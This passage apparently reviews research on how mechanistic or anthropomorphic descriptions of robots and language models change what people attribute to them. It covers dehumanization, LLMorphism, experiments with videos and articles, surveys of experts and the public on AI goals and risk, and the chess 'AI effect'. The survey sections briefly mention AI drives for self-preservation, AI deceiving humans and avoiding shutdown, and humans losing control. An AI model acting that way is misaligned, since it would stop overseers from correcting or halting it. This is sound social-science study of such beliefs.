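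In the first of five studies, 195 people watched a video of the robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more mind to it. They were also more supportive of harsh working conditions, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes and housing workers in tiny capsule rooms (3.04 compared with 2.64 on a 7-point scale, *d* = 0.38).

The second study, with 451 people, tested whether the effect would reverse if the robot was too unlike a human to be included in the same category. When participants read only about the robot's ordinary abilities, such as avoiding obstacles, those who had seen it dance agreed more that people in general are cold, shallow or unsophisticated (3.32 compared with 2.99). When they also read that it had X-ray and infrared vision, those who had seen it dance agreed less (2.83 compared with 3.16). A general feeling that machines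 are making people inferior does not easily explain this reversal, because the more powerful robot should have strengthened that feeling.

A third study, with 651 people, suggests that reading about a machine's emotional skill increases dehumanization more than reading about its intelligence. The average dehumanization score was 3.12 for those who read about a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, 2.92 for those who read about a program that makes medical diagnoses, and 2.86 for those who read about a simple survey tool. All three scores are below the midpoint of 4, so participants mostly rejected the unflattering descriptions of people.

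The remaining studies measured choices with real consequences. In one, 280 people read an article that emphasized either AI's emotional skills or its emotional limitations. They then rated a typical person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human). Ratings averaged 77.8 after the article about skills and 83.4 after the article about limitations. Participants also read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between an Amazon gift card and a Costco one. Among those who had read about AI's skills, 65% chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of those who had read about its limitations.

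The article about limitations also praised people's "intrinsic human empathy", so it may have raised readers' opinion of people. The study had no group that read neither article, so it can't show which article had the effect. Enthusiasm about AI might also make a technology company's gift card more appealing for reasons unrelated to its workers.

In the last study, 331 people read about a customer service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of the company's human staff. When the assistant adapted to customers' emotions, 37% donated, compared with 50% when it summarized customers' details for a human operator. Kim and McGill attribute the difference to participants seeing the operators as less human. Participants could also have thought the staff's work was less stressful when the assistant dealt with upset customers.

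Kim and McGill preregistered all five studies, which limited their freedom to pick favorable analyses. However, most of the main effects on how participants saw or treated people have *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.04. Studies large enough to detect a real effect reliably should produce more values below 0.01. A small, short-lived effect is plausible, but the percentages for gift cards and donations probably overstate its size.

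### People as language models

*LLMorphism* proposes that people may also come to believe that human thought works like a language model. The paper calls this belief "LLMorphism", a narrower version of "mechanomorphism", a 1948 term for interpreting human behavior in terms of machines. It suggests that people see that language models write like people and conclude that people must think like language models. The conclusion doesn't follow, because two systems can produce similar sentences in different ways.

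The paper suggests two reasons the belief might spread. People who notice one similarity between two things tend to assume others. People also borrow the vocabulary of new technology to describe the mind, as they once did with hydraulics and clockwork. Someone who calls a false memory a "hallucination" and a conversation "prompting" may gradually come to think of a friend's opinions as output from training data.

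This is a hypothesis, and the paper acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. It is also unclear who is most likely to hold it, since frequent use of language models might encourage the belief, while technical knowledge of them might make their differences from human thought more obvious. Some comparisons between people and language models are legitimate, because people do predict upcoming words and recombine what they have learned. A questionnaire would have to distinguish these reasonable beliefs from the claim that human thought consists of nothing else.

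Unlike dehumanization as usually understood, LLMorphism need not involve contempt, and people can apply it to themselves. It is also closer to a mechanistic explanation than a photograph of a body is, because it explains how thoughts and actions arise. The paper warns that describing an action as pattern completion could displace questions about the person's reasons, which would be a form of bypassing.

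Like reading Crick's passage, believing that everyone is a machine may do little to change how people blame a particular offender. The belief might matter more when an employer is deciding whether to replace a worker, because output may then seem to be the only thing to compare.

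## Describing robots and language models as mechanisms

Most people assume that a thief has wishes before they hear anything about his neurons, but they already know that a robot or chatbot runs on a program. A mechanistic description of the machine may therefore tell them little new, and it can lower the agency they attribute to the machine only if they attributed some to begin with.

### Robots

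How much agency people attribute to a robot depends partly on what it is doing. Marchesi and colleagues showed people stories about the robot iCub and had them choose between a mechanistic and a mentalistic sentence for each. Participants leaned slightly toward the mechanistic sentences on average but preferred the mentalistic ones for some stories. Because everyone saw both sentences, the test measures which description people already favor and can't show whether hearing one of them changes their minds.

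People's attributions also vary with their wider beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes research by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged different interpretations of scenes between humans and robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (that objects or places can have a spirit) were more likely to attribute thought to a robot, but not emotion. Among Western participants, animistic beliefs were associated with attributing emotion but not thought. The same description of a robot's program could therefore contradict one listener's beliefs and confirm another's.

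Other studies vary the robot itself and find that people attribute more mental capacities to robots that look and behave more like humans, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. But when a robot turns to look at someone, that person gets new evidence about what it can do, which a new description of the same robot doesn't provide.

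Users of ELIZA, an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy on the basis of superficial cues, a tendency researchers call the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression of understanding soon fades with ELIZA but persists with modern language models.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* compares the impression that a chatbot has a mind to seeing a face in a cloud. People still see the face when they know the cloud is water vapor, and they may still respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind when they know it is a program. If that is right, a mechanistic explanation could change what people say about a chatbot without changing how they treat it. The comparison is only a proposal, and most experiments on language models measure what people say.

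### Videos about a machine, a tool and a companion

In the most direct test, run in November 2024, researchers randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch one of three videos about language models or no video. The participants had no programming experience and knew little about AI. The researchers based the videos partly on Dennett's stances. All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and section on how models learn from large amounts of text.

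The narrator of the machine video explained next-word prediction with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might continue with "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covered uses such as summarizing text and gave tips on writing requests. Viewers of the companion video heard that talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend who cares about them, and that such models are "social and intelligent beings".

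Participants then rated language models on 40 capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological. Intentions, beliefs, thoughts and free will were all in the emotional group.

| Capacities | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (reasoning, remembering and others) | 5.00 | 4.47 |
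| Emotional (intentions, free will and others) | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Overall | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The companion video raised cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not just repeating its specific claims. They may still have deferred to its general message, since the narrator told them the models understand people.

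The researchers concluded that the machine and tool videos did not change how much mind people attributed to language models. Viewers had not ignored the machine video, since they felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 compared with 4.48 on a 7-point scale) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 compared with 4.70). People who watched any of the videos were also more confident in their ratings of the models' mental capacities. A mechanistic explanation may therefore make people surer of an opinion they already hold.

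The companion group credited language models with more mental capacities than the tool group did, but trusted the models' output less (4.31 compared with 4.77). Measuring only trust could therefore give a misleading picture of how much mind people attribute to an AI system.

### Could the experiment have missed a fall?

The paper doesn't state an average for the machine group or test it against the group that saw no video, but the published figures allow an estimate. The no-video group averaged 2.44, and all participants outside the companion group averaged 2.40. Because the groups were almost equal in size, the average for the machine and tool groups together must have been about

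$$\frac{3 \times 2.40 - 2.44}{2} = 2.38$$

The machine-video group's average was only 0.06 points below the no-video group's. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between groups of about 0.3 points or more. The companion video raised the average by 0.32 points compared with no video. The experiment would probably have detected a fall of that size from the machine video, but it could easily have missed one half as large.

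The low starting point makes a fall even harder to detect. Emotional ratings averaged 1.62 outside the companion group, and the lowest possible answer was 1, so they could have fallen by at most 0.62 points. Physiological ratings were already close to 1. The overall score is also the simple average of the three group scores, so if the machine video had lowered emotional ratings by 0.2 points and changed nothing else, the overall score would have fallen by only 0.07, about the size of the estimated gap.

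The experiment therefore can't rule out that the machine video lowered ratings of intentions. Many participants must have given intentions and similar capacities the lowest rating, and no description could have lowered those answers. A better test would recruit people who already attribute a good deal of mind to a chatbot, such as regular users of companion apps. Almost four in five participants had never heard of Replika, one of the best-known companion apps.

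Cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall, so the low starting point doesn't explain why people who had just learned about next-word prediction showed no clear sign of doubting that a model can reason. The script may be one reason. The narrator asked viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer, suggested that they had "paid attention" to certain clues, and said that attention in a language model works similarly. She also called one step "context understanding". The explanation may therefore have given viewers no reason to lower their ratings, because they could reasonably have concluded that the mechanism is how a model understands a sentence, much as activity in the motor cortex is how a man carries out his intention to raise his arm.

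Some participants may also have learned little that was relevant because they already had a mechanistic explanation. For example, someone may already believe that a chatbot writes friendly replies because it has learned from millions of human conversations.

### Relying on a model's answers

In August 2025, the researchers showed the same videos to another 604 people, again with one group that saw no video. This time participants rated only ten capacities, including intentions and free will. They also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of its explanations contradicted themselves. In one explanation, Theta wrote that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, and then that the government had banned diving there.

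The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, and the researchers found no sign that the effects of the videos had changed since the first experiment. Cognitive ratings were lower than in 2024 (5.22 compared with 5.58). Public opinion may have shifted, but the researchers had also changed whom they recruited, from people who said they knew little about AI to people who rarely used language models.

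The videos did not significantly affect how often people chose the same answer as Theta, which was 74% to 77% of the time in every group. But the machine group was more sensitive to contradictions. Across all participants, agreement with Theta dropped from 85% when its explanation was consistent to 62% when it contradicted itself. In the machine group, agreement dropped from 87% to 57%, and the size of the drop differed significantly between groups (*p* = 0.012).

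This result shows that a mechanistic explanation can change how people use a model even if it doesn't clearly change how much mind they attribute to it. Someone who has learned that a model picks each word by probability has a reason to watch for contradictions, whatever they think about its intentions. But the extra caution did not necessarily help, because the researchers had made Theta's answers right as often when its explanations were contradictory as when they were consistent.

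People who gave language models higher cognitive ratings agreed with Theta more often, with each extra point associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement. Emotional ratings, which included intentions, were not clearly related to agreement. When deciding whether to accept a factual answer, people seem to care more about the model's competence than about whether it wants anything.

Using Theta also lowered some ratings. In the companion group, people who had already answered the questions gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than people who had only watched the video (5.83). The tool group showed a similar difference (4.79 compared with 5.33). These drops are about as large as the rise that the companion video had produced in 2024. The evidence is fairly weak, because the three video groups combined showed no significant change. If the result holds up, answering eight questions with an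 unreliable model can undo much of the effect of a flattering description.

### Rewording the same articles

A mechanistic explanation adds information about how a system works. Writers can also make a system sound like a mechanism by changing only the verbs they use to describe it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the program as a speaker. Critics of such language worry that it leads people to overestimate what AI can do.

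In an early study, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) compared descriptions of AI products with and without anthropomorphic wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, reporting that the wording had no overall effect on trust, though its effect may depend on the technology and the phrasing.

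Telling people about a chatbot's motives seems to matter more than replacing "the model thinks about the problem" with "the model processes the problem". Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that priming people's beliefs about an AI can make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. That a chatbot cares about its users is new information about it, while most readers may see the change of verb as a matter of style.

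Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues tested a wider range of opinions about AI. Participants read seven or eight pages of edited articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. The researchers wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain version of each set. For example, the anthropomorphic version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version states that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The plain versions also tended to describe people as acting, so that companies use recommendation systems to make predictions instead of the systems making them.

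A fifth group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's views. The analysis included the 815 of 900 people who passed a reading test. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society, for a total of 13 outcomes.

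When Hou and colleagues combined the articles about language models and recommendation systems, the Bayes factors favored no effect of the wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, the Bayes factors favored no effect on seven outcomes and were inconclusive for six.

None of these outcomes measured whether people think AI has a mind or goals. The two closest were people's views on how responsible the AI system itself is for harm and on whether humans might lose control of AI. For language models, both results were inconclusive. The data on responsibility were 2.8 times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one, and the data on control were 1.9 times more probable, both below the factor of 3 that Hou and colleagues required to count a result as evidence.

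The differences were small but in the direction critics of anthropomorphic language would predict. Agreement that humans might lose control fell by 0.29 points among people who read the anthropomorphic articles about language models and by 0.41 among those who read the plain ones, a gap of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. The reported *p*-value of 0.12 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.28, so a gap of a quarter of a point is possible.

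Participants read about harmful incidents and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least (3). The AI system's average rank moved from 2.17 to 2.19 after the anthropomorphic articles and from 2.18 to 2.25 after the plain ones. Before reading the articles, participants already ranked the AI system almost as responsible as its developer, whose average rank was about 2. They apparently did not need anthropomorphic articles to hold a program partly responsible, although the ranking did not let them answer that it bore no responsibility.

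The study also tested whether readers adopted the articles' wording. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and the researchers counted phrases that treated the chatbot as a humanlike agent. For language models, the data were 18 times more probable if the two versions of the articles had the same effect on participants' wording than if the effects differed.

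### How small an effect the reading study could detect

In calculating their Bayes factors, Hou and colleagues treated half a point on a five-point scale as a small but meaningful effect. They then repeated the analysis using a quarter of a point. In that analysis, only two of the 13 outcomes for language models still reached the threshold for evidence of no effect: whether people would rather have an AI system than a doctor manage their treatment, and whether AI is good for society. The study therefore provides fairly good evidence against effects of half a point but much weaker evidence against effects of a quarter of a point.

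After reading the articles about danger, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. These two effects were clear, but the change in their answers about loss of control was inconclusive. Taken alone, the inconclusive result leaves open the possibility that no single reading session could have changed those answers, in which case the lack of a clear wording effect would mean little.

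But the statements about control that people rated before the reading differed from those they rated afterwards. One of the earlier statements was that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which is easy to accept, while one of the later ones was that humans may no longer be able to turn off very advanced systems. Average agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme. Comparing the groups with one another is fairer, since they all rated the same statements.

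| Articles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 3.18 | 2.49 |

All five groups started at about the same level. Afterwards, people who had read about danger were the most worried about losing control, and those who had read about recommendation systems were the least. Agreement fell by roughly 0.35 points after the articles about language models and 0.72 after those about recommendation systems. Each of these combined groups had more than 330 people, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

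Hou and colleagues did not report this comparison, but it suggests that what people have just read affects their answers about control. The subject of the articles made about three times as much difference as the wording of the articles about language models. Readers may have had different systems in mind when they answered, and a program that recommends films seems easier to turn off than one that writes software.

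### Acting out a model's training

People might take a mechanism more seriously if they worked through it themselves. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. They choose the next token in a text, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. A display shows the penalty or reward changing after each choice. The tutorial therefore covers training by reward, which the machine video left out.

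The researchers recruited US adults in December 2025 and analyzed data from 274 of them. About half did the tutorial, and the others watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The tutorial group rated their understanding of AI higher than the video group did (55.2 compared with 51.4, out of 70). Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale in both groups, with no significant difference between those who learned about the mechanism and those who learned about the history.

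Participants then interacted with an AI system that tried to persuade them to donate to a charity, give money for no stated cause, or book a particular hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For example, if half of the comparison group had been persuaded, about 37% of the tutorial group would have been. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.045), and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction.

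Besides explaining a mechanism, the tutorial showed participants examples of manipulation, had them produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and taught them how language models use emotional appeals and personal details. Those lessons could have made people wary even if they had learned nothing about tokens or rewards. But the tutorial did not make people suspicious of everything. Tutorial participants who dealt with the hotel system rated it as more ethical than the comparison group did (5.57 compared with 4.88 out of 7).

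Fan and colleagues did not measure whether participants thought a language model has a mind or goals. Their tutorial could raise attributions of goals, because in its last stage participants choose whatever earns the higher reward. To test this, researchers could have some people stop after the token-prediction stage and others finish the tutorial, then ask both groups how persistently a language model would pursue a task. A difference would show that the effect of a mechanistic explanation depends on which part of the mechanism it describes.

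### Explaining a mechanism without denying goals

So far, these experiments provide no clear evidence that mechanistic wording lowers the agency people attribute to AI. The evidence is thin because only the two video experiments measured attributions of mind after a mechanistic explanation, and they used the same script. Their results make a large fall unlikely but can't exclude a small one, especially in ratings of intentions. Participants also rated language models in general, not an AI agent using tools to carry out a task, where the question of goals matters more in practice.

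None of these texts included the claim that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore has no goals. Such a claim is a deflationary framing, which presents a system's mechanism as a reason to deny that it has a mind or goals. The narrator of the machine video said that models "simply predict what word comes next", but she left viewers to draw their own conclusions. In Nahmias's pilot study about brain scans, far more readers saw evidence against free will when the article presented the findings as such evidence. An explicit denial of goals might likewise have a much larger effect than an explanation of the mechanism alone.

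To find out, researchers could show everyone the machine video and vary only its last sentence. One group would hear that the model therefore has no goals, another would hear that predicting words is how the model carries out its tasks, and a third would hear neither. Participants might repeat the narrator's conclusion when asked whether the model has goals, so the researchers should also ask them to predict behavior, such as how likely an AI agent is to try another method when its usual way of repairing a program fails. These predictions are less likely to start near the bottom of the scale, and the researchers could check them against what the agent does.

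## Surveys of who sees AI as a tool and who sees a risk

The experiments with videos and articles tested the effect of spending a few minutes with a description. Surveys that include AI researchers cover a much wider range of knowledge, because researchers have spent years working with AI systems. These surveys can show whether people who regard AI as a tool also think it has fewer goals and expect less danger from it, but not which belief came first.

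### Beliefs that go together among experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning. Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading conference, and only about one in ten replied. Those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Thirty-seven percent agreed with the statement "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives". They also tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that humans can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool". People with the contrasting outlook, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control,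 and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

These outlooks are sets of correlated answers, not two separate groups of people. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

The word "own" also makes the statement about tools ambiguous. An agent repairing a program pursues a goal that its user gave it, and an observer can use that goal to predict what it will do. Someone could therefore agree that the agent has no goals of its own and still consider it as goal-directed as its behavior warrants. AI can also be dangerous without having goals. One participant wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

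Field warns that rapid progress can make surveys of AI experts invalid within a few years, so this survey's answers are best read as a record of opinion when it was taken. At that time, only 27% of participants thought existing methods could produce AI that does better research than the best human scientists.

### Professions and knowledge of safety research

Field also compared average agreement across professions:

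| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers and people in industry differed by 2 points on whether the risks are overstated, but by less than 1 point on whether AIs will lack goals and by 0.35 points on self-preservation. Disagreement about goals may therefore only partly explain why they disagree about danger. These comparisons are rough, since at most about ten participants were safety researchers, and most of them came from a fellowship program that Field also belonged to.

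Participants also reported how well they knew some ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation, help achieve most goals. Among those familiar with it, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 people were familiar with it, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from roughly −9 to 33 points.

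The evidence for a link with beliefs about control is better. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Neither result shows what happens when people learn how a model works, because both ideas come from arguments about what an AI might do. The participants most concerned about catastrophe knew slightly less than the others about machine learning itself.

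### Knowing the machinery and using the product

Comparing AI researchers with the public is only a rough natural test of whether technical knowledge makes people see less of a mind in AI, because the two groups also differ in education, occupation and interest in the subject. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asking both groups the same questions about experience rather than agency.

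| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Overall, the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly, but researchers were significantly less inclined to think that AI will never have experience. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing how AI works leads people to rule out that it could have a mind. The researchers seem to doubt that current systems have experience without doubting that a machine could have it.

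The medians also don't show how widely people disagree. US adults' average probability for 2024 was 16%, over three times the median, because some people gave much higher answers than most. According to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), about one in five US adults in 2023 thought some AI was already sentient.

Researchers were less likely than the public to think that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it (46% compared with 59%). Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, but there was no task in the survey that most researchers thought required it. An engineer may therefore think that a system feels nothing but still expect it to be highly capable, and the danger from what a system does depends on its capability.

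*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that most US participants in a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) attributed some conscious experience to language models. Those who were more familiar with AI systems from using them attributed more.

Using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it works. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, describes a US poll about what AI does when it answers a question. Only 28% of people said it guesses which words should come next, and regular users did no better (27%). Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a human writes the answers. People can therefore regard AI as just a machine while being wrong about how it works, since a database or a script seems to leave even less room for goals than prediction does.

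Frequent users also worry less about AI overall. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, found that 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. But heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect harm to jobs (57% and 58%) and to privacy (69% and 68%).

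Whether people who know more about AI worry more about it depends on how pollsters measure knowledge. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 72% thought that "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" was a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts, compared with 62% of those with moderate scores and 56% of those with low scores.

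Part of this link is built into the score, because people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, which is already a reason to worry about its goals. However, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely to support unrestricted development (46%) than people with low scores (39%), and people who work in AI or machine learning were more likely still (52%). Both groups may know more about building AI than about how it can misbehave, or have more to gain from its development.

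### Polls that ask about goals

Most polls about AI measure people's hopes and fears without asking whether they think AI has goals. An exception is the Sentience Institute's *AIMS survey supplement 2023* (2023), which asked 1,099 US adults to what extent current language models had each of 14 capacities, including "deciding their own goals", "having their own motivations" and "seeking power". Answers about these three capacities tended to go together, so people who thought the models had goals also tended to think they sought power. These answers formed a separate group from those about reasoning or feelings.

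That should make models seem more dangerous, yet people who attributed more of the 14 capacities to them saw AI as less of a threat. Field's experts showed the reverse pattern, as those who saw AI as a tool tended to be less concerned. The mix of capacities may explain the difference. They included being friendly with humans, upholding human values and "maintaining human-safe goals", and anyone who thinks models have these has a reason to feel safer. The Sentience Institute did not report how the answers about goals alone related to perceived threat, but it published the data, so researchers could check.

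California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reports a poll of the outlet's own readers, in which 76% agreed that advanced AI systems "will develop objectives not explicitly specified by humans", and 69% disagreed that humans will be able to keep control of increasingly advanced systems. The first statement avoids the ambiguity of "own goals" because it refers to objectives that nobody gave the system. But the readers were not a representative sample, so the figures can't show what the public thinks.

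The Future of Life Institute's pollsters told participants that expert-level AI means systems that "can independently pursue complex goals", so they could not measure whether people expect AI to have goals. Their question measures how much people worry about harmful goals after being told that such systems have goals.

General concern about AI is a poor measure of whether people think it has goals. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 40% of 5,119 US adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. When it asked which type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, most people expected harm to privacy, jobs and children's safety online. A person can have all of these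 worries and still think of AI purely as a tool that companies and criminals use.

### Why the tool view goes with less concern among experts

The link Field found has three plausible explanations. Seeing AI as a tool may make people less worried, because a tool won't resist being turned off. Or people who are not worried may find it easier to see AI as a tool. Or training and profession may shape both beliefs, so that engineers learn to talk about software as a tool and spend their time on everyday failures instead of catastrophes.

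The figures for each profession allow a rough check of the third explanation. If profession were responsible for the whole link, then within each profession, people who hold the tool view would be just as worried as their colleagues. The correlation across all participants would then come only from differences between the professions' averages:

$$r_{\text{between}} = \frac{\sum_g p_g(\bar{x}_g - \bar{x})(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})}{s_x s_y}$$

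Here *p*<sub>g</sub> is the share of participants in profession *g*, *x* is agreement that AIs will be tools without goals, *y* is agreement that the risks are overstated, and *s* is the standard deviation of each. Field's figures give a value of about 0.1. Field counted two beliefs as linked only if their correlation was at least 0.25, so profession probably accounts for less than half of the link. But the "academic" category may include people with very different training.

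The second explanation is plausible because people's wishes can influence which causes they accept, as with the genetic causes of good and bad behavior. Participants who wanted developers to build superhuman AI scientists soon tended to agree that we can always turn AIs off (3.4 on the 5-point scale), while those who wanted nobody ever to build them tended to disagree (1.8). People who want the technology may prefer to believe it is controllable, but it is equally possible that they want it because they already believe this.

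Testing whether the tool view lowers concern requires changing that view and then measuring concern. Hou and colleagues' randomized test of wording came close to doing this, but its result on loss of control was inconclusive. Field also ran a small experiment that randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention catastrophe. The texts had no clear effect on their beliefs. However, only 87 people reached the questions after the reading, or about 22 per text, so a comparison of two texts could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. The warnings also contained many arguments, so even a clear effect would not have shown that beliefs about goals were responsible.

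A better experiment would give everyone the same account of what an AI agent did, such as deleting a company's files, and vary only the evidence about whether it was pursuing a goal. If seeing AI as a tool lowers concern, people shown evidence of a goal should be more worried. To test whether concern also affects how people see AI, researchers could raise concern without mentioning AI's goals, for example by describing how criminals use AI for fraud, and see whether people then credit AI with more goals of its own. To measure the effect of studying machine learning, they could survey students before and after a degree in the subject and compare them with similar applicants who were not admitted.

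Surveying the same people repeatedly would be cheaper. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of its participants twice in 2026, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64. This suggests many people's views changed, although some of the difference is probably random variation in their answers. If both interviews had included a question about goals, researchers could have checked whether people who credited AI with more goals in the spring became more worried by the summer, or whether the worry came first.

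## Solved tasks reclassified as mere computation

Opinions about AI also change because the machines improve. When a program masters a task that people thought required intelligence, some of them decide that the task never required it. This reclassification of the task as mere computation is called the AI effect.

People often credit the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the line "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". On the *CV* page of his website, Tesler words it differently and dates it to about 1970: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe only humans have, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

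Pamela McCorduck described the same pattern in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. Once an AI program works, other fields absorb it, which leaves AI researchers with the unsolved problems. In an essay for the website Edge, she called the definition of "thinking" a social matter, not a scientific one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that people regard a system as "just computation" once they understand it.

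Tesler holds that a machine's success is enough, whether or not people know how it works, while Brooks holds that the explanation lowers people's opinion. Only Brooks's account therefore concerns mechanistic explanations. Familiarity could also be responsible. Van Gelder (1997), in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, observed that people lose to arcade games and pocket chess machines so often that they no longer notice. The owner of a pocket chess machine may stop being impressed without learning anything about its program.

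### What chess was supposed to require

Shannon (1950) argued in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, because people generally thought skilful chess required thinking, a good chess program would force them either to admit that a machine could think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

He also described how such a program could work. It scores a position by adding up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), with adjustments for things like weak pawns and freedom of movement. It then looks ahead, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. If *P*<sub>ij</sub> is the position after the program's move *i* and the opponent's reply *j*, and *f* is the score, the program plays the move that achieves

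$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

In Shannon's example, the program has three moves, whose worst outcomes score +1, −7 and −6, so it plays the first. A program can look further ahead by repeating the same steps, but not to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves in each position and 40 moves by each player, there are roughly 10<sup>120</sup> ways to continue. A machine that checked a million a second would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

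The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a pure chess program could ever beat everyone. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that any unbeatable program would have general intelligence and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won mainly by brute force, according to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), working through its legal moves, the replies to each, and its own responses to those. An essay in the Washington Examiner puts its speed at 200 million operations a second, or 36 billion outcomes in the three minutes allowed for an average move. In February 1996 it won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2 (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). In May 1997 it won a second match 3.5–2.5 (Chabris,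 *Brave New Chess World*).

### What people said next

Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess by the end of the 1996 match, even though Deep Blue lost. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times story in The Spokesman-Review. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker. He had once ranked chess with music and literature as a creative pursuit, but now ranked it lower because he thought music and literature require a soul.

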